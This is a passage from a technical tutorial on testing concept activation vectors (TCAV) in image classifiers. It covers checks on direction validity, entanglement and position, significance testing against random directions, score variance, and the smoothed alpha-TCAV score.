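| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Linear classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
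| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell most of the way to chance on new backgrounds. Segmentation directions were the least affected, but they require outlined objects and tend to favour textures, such as the shiny metal of a car. Pooling raised hard accuracy for every estimator, which is another reason to use it when position doesn't matter.

The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy, which weakens the case for using it as the default estimator. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't remove the features that accompany the concept. If grass appears in 99 of 100 horse pictures, the one picture without it barely changes the average. Classifiers improved with more data because they can adjust to such exceptions. The difference of means instead needs more varied backgrounds or a contrasting comparison set.

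Pooling also makes directions more repeatable. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) defines a direction's stability as a score for how well it separates its concept from other concepts, multiplied by the average cosine similarity between 15 refits. In the earliest layer tested in an object detector, the average similarity was 0.98 for pooled refits and 0.35 for unpooled ones. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 examples per concept. Low stability is a reason to distrust a direction, but a stable direction can still stand for the wrong concept, such as grass.

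### Agreement between layers

Nicolson and colleagues examined three further properties that can make a direction misleading: inconsistency across layers, entanglement with other concepts, and dependence on position. They ran many of their tests on Elements, a set of computer-drawn pictures in which they controlled the colour, shape and texture of every object.

Let $g$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a$ of one layer into those of a later layer. Two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the same concept are consistent if, for every input,

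$$g(a+v_1)=g(a)+v_2.$$

A step along $v_1$ in the earlier layer then has the same effect as a step along $v_2$ in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires $g$ to be linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step of $v_1$. Ordinary networks don't have this form. Many of their layers set negative values to zero. Adding 1 to a value of 2 therefore raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to a value of −3 changes nothing, so no single $v_2$ matches both cases.

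To test consistency, they measured the distance between the two sides of the equation. For stripes in a ResNet-50, the distance was smaller for directions fitted in the usual way than for random ones, but even a $v_2$ optimised to minimise it left an error. Some inconsistency is therefore unavoidable, but in practice it matters only if it changes the conclusion. To check this, they computed TCAV scores for 96 pairs of class and concept on ImageNet and noted for each layer whether the score was above or below the average for random directions. In 14% of the pairs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. In Elements, the scores of the "cross" shape for solid red squares led to opposite conclusions at two neighbouring layers, even though the linear classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at both.

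They recommend fitting directions in several layers. Testing a concept with a known effect can help researchers choose among them. ImageNet has 117 classes of dog breed, so a step along a "dog" direction should raise the scores for those classes more than for others. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this pattern in most layers of ResNet50, but not clearly in several late layers.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead merges the directions from all layers into one and translates the result back into each layer. The scores then vary much less across layers. But training directly minimises this variance, so the agreement is partly built in and is not independent evidence that the merged direction is right.

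### Entanglement with other concepts

A direction for one concept is entangled with a second concept if it also separates examples of the second from examples without it. Nicolson and colleagues' definition requires every example with the second concept to lie further along the direction than every example without it. In practice, they use a less strict test. They fit 30 directions per concept, each with a different random comparison set, and tabulate the average cosine similarities between concepts. They leave out pairs of directions fitted with the same comparison set, which avoids the shared sampling error described above.

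Networks were trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, the directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, a small similarity appeared. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two directions were almost as similar to each other as directions from repeated fits of "red". Mutually exclusive concepts had negative similarities, so a direction for "red" also represented "not green" and "not blue".

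The recommendation is to check that related concepts have the expected similarities, and to remember that a positive TCAV score may come from a concept entangled with the intended one. The same care is needed with photographs, because Rane and colleagues describe a case in which moving along a "necktie" direction in a generative model also gave people moustaches.

A more direct test is to score each linear classifier on the labels of every other concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this for two language models. Classifiers in the middle layers were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on the others. The test needs examples in which the concepts vary independently. For example, if most people with neckties in the test pictures also have beards, even a perfect necktie direction will appear to detect beards.

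### Dependence on position

A direction depends on position if pictures with the concept in one place lie further along it than pictures with the concept in another. To test for this in a convolutional network, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the weights by grid position and compute the length at each one:

$$s_p=\sqrt{\sum_c v_{pc}^2}.$$

A map of these lengths, called spatial norms, shows which parts of the picture can affect the concept sensitivity. The map uses lengths because positive and negative weights would cancel in an average.

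When the example pictures had the concept on the left, the map was brightest on the left. Such directions were then used to study a network trained to recognise classes like "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from that of random directions.

They recommend inspecting the map for every concept. Single directions for "striped" had uneven maps even though the stripes had no fixed place, and only the average over many fits was even. Flipping the example pictures at random may help, but the effect can be limited. For dark borders around skin photographs, flipping improved accuracy but barely changed the map, which was brightest at the top.

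### Looking at pictures

As a first step, Kim and colleagues checked by eye whether their directions matched the intended concepts. They sorted new pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and the direction. Among pictures of stripes, a "CEO" direction ranked pinstripes highest, and among pictures of neckties, a "model women" direction ranked women wearing neckties highest. They took these rankings as evidence that the directions matched the concepts. But the pinstripe result is equally consistent with the "CEO" direction standing for business suits. They also note that sorting can reveal biases in the examples, which is probably a better use for it.

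Sorting pictures by similarity shows only the extremes unless the tester also looks at the middle and bottom of the ranking. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that laying a map of the contributions $\phi_p$ over the picture exposed accompanying features more effectively than sorting did. For "building", these maps often highlighted the upper corners, possibly because the classifier was responding to sky.

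The other common visual check starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations align with the direction as closely as possible. The images can reveal what accompanies a concept, such as the water around boats and hay around horses that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw. But a recognisable horse is weak evidence that the direction works as intended on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) synthesised images for the class outputs of an image classifier. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthesised cat were about as different from those for photographs of cats as the activations for photographs of other classes were. They also altered a network so that its synthesised images showed the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell by less than half a percentage point. They tested single units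 rather than concept directions, but the method of synthesis is much the same. They recommend using such images to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis.

Editing a real input avoids some of these problems. In *Concept backpropagation*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) look for the smallest change to an input that raises the linear classifier's output, then inspect what else changed. When they raised the ratio of bedrooms to occupants in inputs to a network trained on housing data, the total number of rooms also rose considerably in three of five examples, a sign of entanglement. With images, small changes to the pixels produced only faint noise, so they instead changed the compressed code of a second network that reconstructs pictures. That network may introduce its own side effects.

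All these checks risk confirmation bias, because the tester chose the concept and knows what to look for. A safer procedure is to place the group of pictures for the direction among groups for random and false-positive directions, and ask people who don't know the labels what the pictures in each group have in common.

### The order of the checks

Testers should run these checks before they see any TCAV scores, because a bad direction can produce convincing scores. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a melanoma classifier and concepts labelled by experts. With random comparison pictures, the linear classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Comparing each concept with lesions that lacked it raised this to 60–75%. The direction for "regular vascular structures" was then positively similar to only one other direction, the one for "irregular vascular structures". Both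 directions pointed from lesions without visible vessels to lesions with them, so they may have stood mainly for the presence of vessels. The TCAV scores nevertheless agreed across layers for many concepts, and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the scores for the medical concepts had no meaningful interpretation.

The cheapest checks come first:

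| Check | Result that should stop the test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy near chance |
| Refits with new comparison pictures | Refits no more alike than directions for random pictures |
| False-positive direction | Accuracy about equal to the ordinary direction's |
| New backgrounds, or edits to other suspected features | Accuracy near chance |
| Similarity to other concepts | Similar directions for opposite concepts, or another concept as similar as a refit |
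| Map of spatial norms | Weight concentrated where the concept has no reason to be |
| Pictures judged without labels | Judges name a different concept |
| TCAV scores in several layers | Significant scores with opposite signs and no independent reason to prefer a layer |

The accuracy check should include pictures like those in the class under test. According to *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), many vision models learn the same concept separately for each of several regimes, so a direction learned from fabric swatches may not apply to zebras. Nicolson and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy in their experiments on Elements and ImageNet, which is a reasonable minimum for simple visual concepts.

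When a check fails, the tester usually needs better examples. They can vary the backgrounds more, add false positives to the negative examples, or directly compare two opposite concepts. The tester should then repeat all the checks on new pictures, because passing a check on the old pictures is less informative if the examples were chosen to pass it.

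## Computing the TCAV score and checking that it repeats

Computing a TCAV score from a checked direction takes little work, but it takes more work to find out whether other examples would have given the same score, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

### From the gradient to a sensitivity

Let $a=f(x)$ be the activations for one input. A small step $\epsilon$ along the concept direction $v$ changes each activation $a_i$ by $\epsilon v_i$. Each of these changes alters the logit by roughly its own gradient entry times the size of the change, and the effects add up:

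$$h_k(a+\epsilon v)=h_k(a)+\epsilon\sum_i\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial a_i}v_i+o(\epsilon).$$

The last term shrinks faster than $\epsilon$, and the sum is the dot product of the gradient and the direction. Subtracting $h_k(a)$, dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ go to zero therefore leaves the concept sensitivity, $S_k(x)=\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v$.

For example, if the gradient is $(2,-1,0.5)$ and the direction is $(0.6,0.8,0)$, the sensitivity is $1.2-0.8+0=0.4$. A step of 0.1 along the direction raises the logit by about 0.04.

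To get the gradient, the tester runs the network forward on the input once and then backward from the logit to the chosen layer. The same gradient works for every concept, so testing fifty concepts instead of one adds only 49 dot products per input. If the tester fitted $v$ to activations averaged over positions, moving the average by $v$ means adding $v$ at every position, and the sensitivity is the dot product of $v$ with the sum of the gradients at all positions. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* describes this calculation for the melanoma logit.

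The logit can rise while the class becomes less likely. The probability of class $k$ is $p_k=e^{h_k}/\sum_j e^{h_j}$, so its logarithm changes along $v$ at the rate

$$S_k(x)-\sum_j p_j S_j(x).$$

Suppose a network gives "zebra" and "horse" a probability of one half each, and their sensitivities to the concept are 0.4 and 0.9. The log-probability of zebra changes at a rate of $0.4-0.65=-0.25$, where 0.65 is the average of the two sensitivities, so its probability falls although its sensitivity is positive. A tester who wants to know how the concept affects the prediction should therefore also compute the sensitivities of the other likely classes.

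### Counting signs

For a set $X_k$ of inputs labelled $k$, the formula for the TCAV score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S_k(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If five zebra pictures have sensitivities to stripes of 0.9, 0.4, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.3, the TCAV score is 0.6 because three of the five are positive. A slightly different concept direction could change the 0.02 to −0.02, which would lower the score to 0.4 but the average sensitivity only from 0.202 to 0.194.

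The score also does not measure how large the sensitivities are. Three pictures at 0.02 and two at −1 would again give 0.6, although the average is −0.39. Kim and colleagues noted that a tester could use a measure that includes magnitude. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, reports both kinds of score for stripes in 50 zebra pictures. In one layer of GoogleNet, an image classifier from 2014, the TCAV score was 1 with each of two random comparison sets, while the average sensitivity was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other. Some of that gap may come from the lengths of the fitted vectors, but a score of 1 would also hide a real difference. The melanoma audit used the average cosine between gradient and direction to break ties between its highest scores.

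A sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. If the later layers cut off a concept's signal, the score is 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the logit for every input. Counting zeros as positive would not help, because a concept with no effect would then get the highest possible score. This happens under the rule in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021), which counts the inputs whose class probability rises or stays the same after a finite step along the direction. It's safer to report the number of zeros separately.

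*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) saves time by using layers like the last block of ResNet18, where every input has the same gradient $w_k$. At such a layer, a single dot product $w_k\cdot v$ replaces all the forward and backward passes. The paper proposes using the resulting score, which is always 0 or 1, to approximate the scores of the few layers before it. It measures agreement between two layers as one minus the average difference between their TCAV scores, and this agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 up to four layers back. That is a loose match, since an agreement of 0.75 means that the scores differ by 0.25 on average. Even an earlier layer that scored 0.5 for every concept would have an agreement of 0.5, because it would always differ by 0.5 from a score of 0 or 1.

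### Early results on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues first computed TCAV scores for all layers of GoogleNet and the last three layers of Inception V3. In most of these tests, they compared related concepts, such as stripes with dots and zigzags.

Many scores matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others suggested that the networks had learned biases from their training pictures. The concept "female" had a high score for the class "apron", and one racial group had a high score for "ping-pong ball", consistent with an earlier study of the same bias. The scores for race were stronger in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes already mattered in earlier layers.

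Kim and colleagues also altered random noise and ordinary photographs of other things so that the network would classify them as zebras, which it did for at least 99% of each kind. The changes to the photographs were too small to see. For both kinds, the TCAV scores for texture concepts were distributed differently from those of real zebras, and Kim and colleagues suggested that unusual scores might help detect manipulated inputs. Two sets of pictures, both made with a simple one-step attack, are weak evidence for this, especially since an attacker who knew about the check could try to imitate the usual scores.

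The medical application was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use to diagnose it had high scores, and an irrelevant concept had a low one. For grade 1, the scores partly disagreed with medical practice, because aneurysms, which are more common at grade 2, also had a fairly high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result wanted to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

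Here the score pointed to a plausible cause of a known error, but Kim and colleagues did not confirm it, for example by removing the aneurysms from pictures and checking whether the grade changed. The scores for fire engines and grade 4 show that TCAV can produce sensible results, but we would expect the same from any method that detected which concepts usually accompany a class. Only the caption experiment compared the scores with an independent measure of reliance.

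### Testing the score against 0.5

Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, and that direction yields a score. To filter out meaningless ones, Kim and colleagues refitted each direction many times, typically 500, with a new random comparison set each time. They then applied a two-sided t-test to the scores. With $R$ runs, an average score $\bar T$ and a standard deviation $s_T$ between runs, the test statistic is

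$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{s_T/\sqrt R}.$$

A large positive or negative $t$ is unlikely if the true average TCAV score is 0.5. "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. It divided by two, so a threshold of 0.05 became 0.025. A tester who tries 20 concepts in five layers runs 100 tests and would need a threshold of 0.0005.

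Dots had a high score for zebras in one layer of GoogleNet, but the test rejected that result. Among the directions that passed, stripes were always the most important concept.

However, the tester chooses the number of runs, and enough runs make almost any deviation from 0.5 significant. Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Then $t$ is 1.1 with 30 runs, which is not significant, but 4.5 with 500 runs, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

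A more serious problem is that every run uses the same concept pictures. Suppose a tester labels 50 random pictures "concept" and computes the difference of means against 500 fresh sets of 50 random pictures. At a layer where every input has the same gradient $z$, a run scores 1 if the average of $z\cdot a$ is higher for the "concept" pictures than for the fresh set, and 0 otherwise. The average score is therefore the share of fresh sets with a lower average than the "concept" set. Because the "concept" set is also random, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the fresh sets, so the average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the test rejects 0.5 whenever the average score is outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55, so about 90% of such meaningless concepts would pass.

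### Comparing with random directions

Later work usually replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with scores from random directions. Nicolson and colleagues also fitted random directions to pairs of random sets. They compared the scores of these with the scores of their 30 directions per concept, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

$$t=\frac{\bar T_{c}-\bar T_{r}}{\sqrt{s_c^2/R_c+s_r^2/R_r}}.$$

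Here $c$ stands for the concept and $r$ for the random directions. The p-value had to be below 0.01, and each concept's score was judged relative to the average for the random directions.

That average was often very close to 0.5 because swapping random sets A and B reverses the direction between them. This flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of $T$ becomes $1-T$ (ignoring zeros), and the expected score is 0.5 if the order of the sets is arbitrary. In practice, the new test therefore differs little from the old one. It still compares averages and uses the same concept pictures throughout. In the example with meaningless concepts, about 40% would pass with 30 scores on each side and a threshold of 0.01.

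The code in the Captum tutorial has another flaw. It trains a classifier to separate stripes from each of four random sets, then compares the four scores for stripes with the four scores for the random sets from the same pairs. The two scores in each pair come from opposite ends of the same direction, so in the printed results stripes score 0.98 where the random set scores 0.02. The comparison is therefore another test against 0.5 that counts every run twice. If four runs had an average score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an ordinary t-test against 0.5 would give a p-value of 0.058, while the tutorial's method would give 0.005.

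To decide whether a meaningless direction could have produced a score, the tester has to look at how widely such scores vary. Pfau and colleagues did this with a permutation test. They shuffled the labels of the concept examples and the comparison examples, fitted a direction to the shuffled labels, computed its score, and repeated this 500 times. Their score is centred so that zero means no consistent influence. The p-value is the share of shuffled directions whose score is at least as far from zero as the real one:

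$$p=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{n=1}^{500}\mathbb{1}\bigl(|S_n|\ge|S|\bigr).$$

Each shuffle creates a new false concept, so the chance peculiarities of one set of pictures no longer carry over from run to run.

Pfau and colleagues compared the tests on two negative controls in GoogleNet, colour for the class "apron" and texture for "great white shark". The t-test gave a significant result in every case, with or without a correction for multiple testing. The permutation test did so in 5% of cases for aprons and 13% for sharks, and in none after correction. Pfau and colleagues explain that the t-test underestimates the variance of the scores from meaningless directions, and that these scores are not normally distributed.

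The experiment has two weaknesses. The controls were chosen because colour and texture seemed irrelevant to those classes, but nobody measured whether the network ignored them, and it may well respond to the colour of an apron. A test can also avoid false alarms by rarely finding anything. Still, the t-test's result would be suspicious even if some of the controls were bad, because a test that passes every concept filters out nothing.

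The permutation test takes more computation when the tester has many hypotheses. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002. If the tester divides a threshold of 0.05 by more than 25 hypotheses, a concept passes only if none of the shuffled directions matches it. Pfau and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the number of shuffles in proportion to the number of layers.

### Why a repeatable score does not establish reliance

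Repeating the fit only reveals errors that vary between runs. Even a sound test therefore doesn't justify the Captum tutorial's claim that a p-value below 0.05 indicates that "the concept is important for model prediction". If the horse pictures all show pasture, every new comparison set gives a direction that includes pasture, and the scores will agree closely. Likewise, the tilted separator in the brightness example would give the same misleading score in every run.

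The test's null hypothesis also differs from the hypothesis that the network doesn't rely on the concept. If the logit doesn't depend on the concept at all and the direction is exactly right, every sensitivity is zero, so the score is 0 rather than 0.5. Conversely, a network can rely heavily on a concept that raises the logit for half the inputs and lowers it for the rest. The average score is then 0.5, and the concept fails the test.

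Passing this check is still a useful minimum requirement, because if a score changes with the choice of random pictures, there is no stable result to interpret.

### More examples may not steady the score

How much a direction varies between runs depends on the number of examples. For the difference of means, with $n_+$ concept examples and $n_-$ comparison examples, the covariance of the estimated vector is

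$$\Sigma=\frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+}+\frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-},$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ describe how the activations vary within each set. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied what happens when the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random examples $N$ grows. They measured a direction's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries, and proved that it falls in proportion to $1/N$ for the difference of means and, under mild conditions, for logistic regression and SVMs. Ten times as many random examples should therefore cut the variance to a tenth. The sensitivity of a single input is a dot product with the direction, so its variance falls at the same rate.

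Adding random examples can't reduce the first term of the covariance, however. If both sets vary equally and there are 50 concept pictures, raising the number of random pictures from 50 to 1,000 reduces the total variance only from $2/50=0.040$ to $1/50+1/1000=0.021$ of the variance within a set. The usual reruns keep the same concept pictures, so they don't measure the error from the choice of those pictures.

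The TCAV score may not settle even when the direction does. In the experiments of Wenkmann and Garreau, its variance often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is zero or close to it. Suppose that for one input the sensitivity varies between runs like a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The chance that it is positive is

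$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $u$. If $\mu=0$, the chance is one half for every $N$. The sensitivities cluster ever more tightly around zero, but half of them remain positive. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the sign is right 84% of the time with 100 examples and 98% of the time with 400. An input that is merely close to the border therefore settles eventually, though perhaps not with any number of examples that a tester can collect.

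Testing more inputs does not average out this variation, because all inputs are tested against the same concept direction and the signs of their sensitivities tend to flip together. If a tenth of the class has sensitivities near zero and they all flip from positive to negative, the score drops by 0.1 however many pictures the class contains.

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the theory on images, text, tables of personal data, and models that combine images with text. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, fitted 50 directions at each value and repeated the procedure ten times. They summarise the results as a universal decline of about $1/N$ for the direction, but the curves they fitted to their measurements show large differences between estimators. For one layer of ResNet50 and three texture concepts, the curves give these values:

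| Estimator | Direction's variance, $N=10$ | Direction's variance, $N=300$ | Score's standard deviation, $N=10$ | Score's standard deviation, $N=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the direction's variance had fallen exactly as $1/N$, it would have dropped to a thirtieth. Only the difference of means came close to that reduction. The SVM, the default in the original TCAV software, hardly improved, possibly because its fitting procedure is random, which would add variation that more examples cannot remove.

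For these texture concepts, a standard deviation of 0.06 would rarely change a conclusion. In a small network that predicts income from personal data, the standard deviations for SVM directions levelled off at about 0.23 to 0.31, so one run could easily give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5.

Aslam and colleagues also attribute much of the variation in scores to the estimator. They replaced the SVM with a formula that gives the same direction as the difference of means. Across four architectures and five datasets, the scores then varied less, and more of them were significant. This supports using the difference of means to make scores more repeatable.

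### Replacing the sign with a smooth vote

A score that jumps when a sensitivity crosses zero will always be unstable for borderline inputs. In May 2026 Schnoor and colleagues proposed α-TCAV, which replaces the jump with a smooth curve. For $m$ inputs with sensitivities $S_1,\dots,S_m$, the score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\alpha=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi(\alpha S_i).$$

A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but a sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. As it grows, the score approaches ordinary TCAV, and as it shrinks to zero, every score approaches 0.5. With $\alpha=2$, the five zebra pictures give:

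| Sensitivity | Ordinary vote | Smooth vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.964 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.788 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.516 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.492 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.274 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.607** |

Changing the third sensitivity to −0.02 lowers its smooth vote to 0.484 and the average to 0.601. The ordinary score falls to 0.4.

The value of 2 is arbitrary, and it would mean something different in a layer with larger activations. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard error $\tau_i$, the amount by which it would vary if the tester drew new examples. If $z_i$ is the gradient for input $i$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the estimated direction, then

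$$\tau_i^2=z_i^\top\Sigma z_i,\qquad \mathrm{score}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right).$$

The number $\kappa$ now sets the steepness in the same units for every layer. An input with a gradient of zero gets a vote of 0.5.

With the difference of means, the tester doesn't need to compute the huge matrix $\Sigma$. Taking the dot product of each example's activations with $z_i$ gives one number per example. The sensitivity $S_i$ is the difference between the two sets' averages of these numbers, provided the direction has not been rescaled. To get $\tau_i^2$, the tester divides the variance of each set's numbers by the size of the set and adds the two results. The ratio $S_i/\tau_i$ is Welch's $t$ for the two sets of numbers.

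### One direction or many

Schnoor and colleagues compare this score with Multi-TCAV, their name for the common practice of averaging scores over several directions. In their description, the tester divides $N$ examples into $s$ groups of $n=N/s$, fits a direction to each group and averages the scores $T_1,\dots,T_s$:

$$T_{\mathrm{multi}}=\frac1s\sum_{j=1}^s T_j.$$

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing a fixed supply of random pictures among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, because the variance of a single score may not fall with more examples. The variance of the average over $s$ runs falls as $1/s$, a trend they confirmed by dividing 2,000 random pictures in different ways.

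The argument against splitting is that it makes each direction less accurate. With only $n$ examples, the chance of a positive sign is $\Phi(\sqrt n\,\mu/\sigma)$, which is closer to one half than the value for all $N$ examples. Averaging many of these signs reduces the spread but doesn't correct the shift toward one half, so a score can be very stable simply because it is always near 0.5.

Instead of splitting the examples, Schnoor and colleagues fit one direction to all of them and recommend two settings for $\kappa$:

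- With $\kappa=1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate. For a single input this corresponds to $\alpha^\dagger=\sqrt N/\sigma$.
- With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as Multi-TCAV with $s$ groups, and its variance is never larger. This corresponds to $\alpha^*=\sqrt N/(\sigma\sqrt{s-1})$.

Their formulas let a tester compare all four scores for one input. The table assumes five groups, a neutral concept with a true sensitivity of zero, and a positive concept with a true sensitivity two standard errors above zero, where the standard error is the one the tester gets from using all the examples.

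| Score | Neutral: mean | Neutral: standard deviation | Positive: mean | Positive: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one direction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Multi-TCAV, five directions | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa=1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa=1$ | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Splitting helps a great deal for the neutral concept, but for the positive concept it lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.81 and slightly increases the spread. The smooth score with $\kappa=1/2$ reproduces both of Multi-TCAV's averages with less variation, and its variance is about a third lower for neutral concepts.

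The two recommendations differ partly in what they assume is scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau divide only the random examples and reuse all the concept examples in every run. Random pictures are usually plentiful, so a tester can often add runs without making any of them smaller, which makes the objection to splitting much weaker. Concept pictures are scarce, and dividing 50 of them into five groups of ten would use them poorly. But reusing them puts the same sampling error in every run, and averaging the runs cannot reduce it. Smoothing with a standard error that covers both sets accounts for this error, so it is the better choice when concept pictures are few.

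These results assume that, for a fixed input, the sensitivity is normally distributed across samples, which is reasonable for averages over many examples but doubtful for ten or twenty. The guarantee of lower variance for a whole class also assumes that the tester knows $\Sigma$ exactly, but in practice the tester has to estimate it.

Interpreting the score as a probability also requires a flat prior, which treats all possible true sensitivities as equally plausible beforehand. Under this prior, a sensitivity of exactly zero has no probability, so all the probability is divided between positive and negative sensitivities. For a neutral concept and a single input, the vote with $\kappa=1$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one such vote in twenty exceeds 0.95 by chance. A high score does not imply a large sensitivity, because with enough examples even a tiny positive sensitivity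 gives a vote close to 1.

### The bird experiments

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on a standard collection of bird photographs. They kept the representations of a pretrained ResNet18 fixed and trained a nonlinear classifier on top of them, so the gradients could differ between inputs. The tests covered ten attributes and ten species, with 40, 160 or 400 examples per direction. For each setting they drew the examples 250 times, and they repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds. Multi-TCAV used five groups.

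As the theory predicts, the version matched to Multi-TCAV had nearly the same average score as Multi-TCAV and the lowest variance of the four methods. Ordinary TCAV varied the most. The variance of the direction fell roughly as $1/N$, while that of the class scores fell more slowly. Each smooth score gave almost the same ranking of concepts as the method it most resembles, so a tester who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts scores highest gains little from smoothing.

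To measure accuracy, they compared the votes with the signs given by two reference directions, each fitted to many more examples. For one, they pooled all birds with the attribute and all birds without it. This direction may partly represent species, because an attribute is common in some species and rare in others. For the other, they compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the differences. The setting $\kappa=1$ did best against the pooled reference, but the flatter setting was generally more accurate against the within-species one.

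With the balanced reference, the error of some smooth scores grew slightly as the number of examples increased, because more examples made the scores follow the pooled direction more closely, and that direction differs from the balanced one. Schnoor and colleagues conclude that smoothing can account for sampling error but cannot remove confounding from the direction. Both references are still directions in the activations, so the experiment measures whether the scores recover the sign of a derivative, not whether the network relies on the attribute.

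### What to report with a score

The most informative repetition draws new concept examples as well as new comparison examples. If there are too few examples to set some aside, the tester can resample the existing ones with replacement, so that some pictures appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the resulting scores then includes the sampling error from both sets. For the significance test, scores from shuffled labels are a better comparison than a fixed value of 0.5. The correction for multiple testing should count every concept, class and layer tested, including those left out of the final report.

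A report of a TCAV score should include the average sensitivity, the number of inputs with zero sensitivity, and the spread over repetitions. If many sensitivities lie within one or two standard errors of zero, the smooth score is preferable, and the report should also give the value of $\kappa$. At a layer where every input has the same gradient, the average score over repetitions is the share of fitted directions that have a positive dot product with that gradient. An average of 0.8 at such a layer means that one fit in five gave the opposite sign for the whole class, not that the concept raises the logit for 80% of the inputs.

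## Moving and removing a concept in the activations

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes at the start of a step along the concept direction. This rate can change over a large step, such as giving a horse stripes. To measure the effect of a change of realistic size, the tester can make that change in the activations and run the rest of the network.

### Why the gradient can mislead

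Suppose the logit depends on the position $t$ along the concept direction like this:

$$g(t)=\frac{4}{1+e^{-2(t-3)}}.$$

The curve is almost flat at 0, steep at 3 and almost flat again at 6. The table compares the change that the slope predicts for a step of 3 with the actual change:

| Starting point | Slope | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1.99 |
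| 6 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The logit is saturated at 6, so adding more of the concept hardly raises it. A zebra picture may well start at 6 because it already has stripes. Its sensitivity is then close to zero, although moving it back to 3 would lower the logit by 1.99. The slope has the right sign in every row, so an exact concept direction would still give the right TCAV score. But a small error in the direction can flip the sign of a sensitivity of 0.02, and ranking concepts by average sensitivity would put this one far too low.

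Curvature can reverse the sign as well. If the logit is $2t-0.5t^2$, the slope at 0 is 2. A step of 1 raises the logit by 1.5, but a step of 5 lowers it by 2.5.

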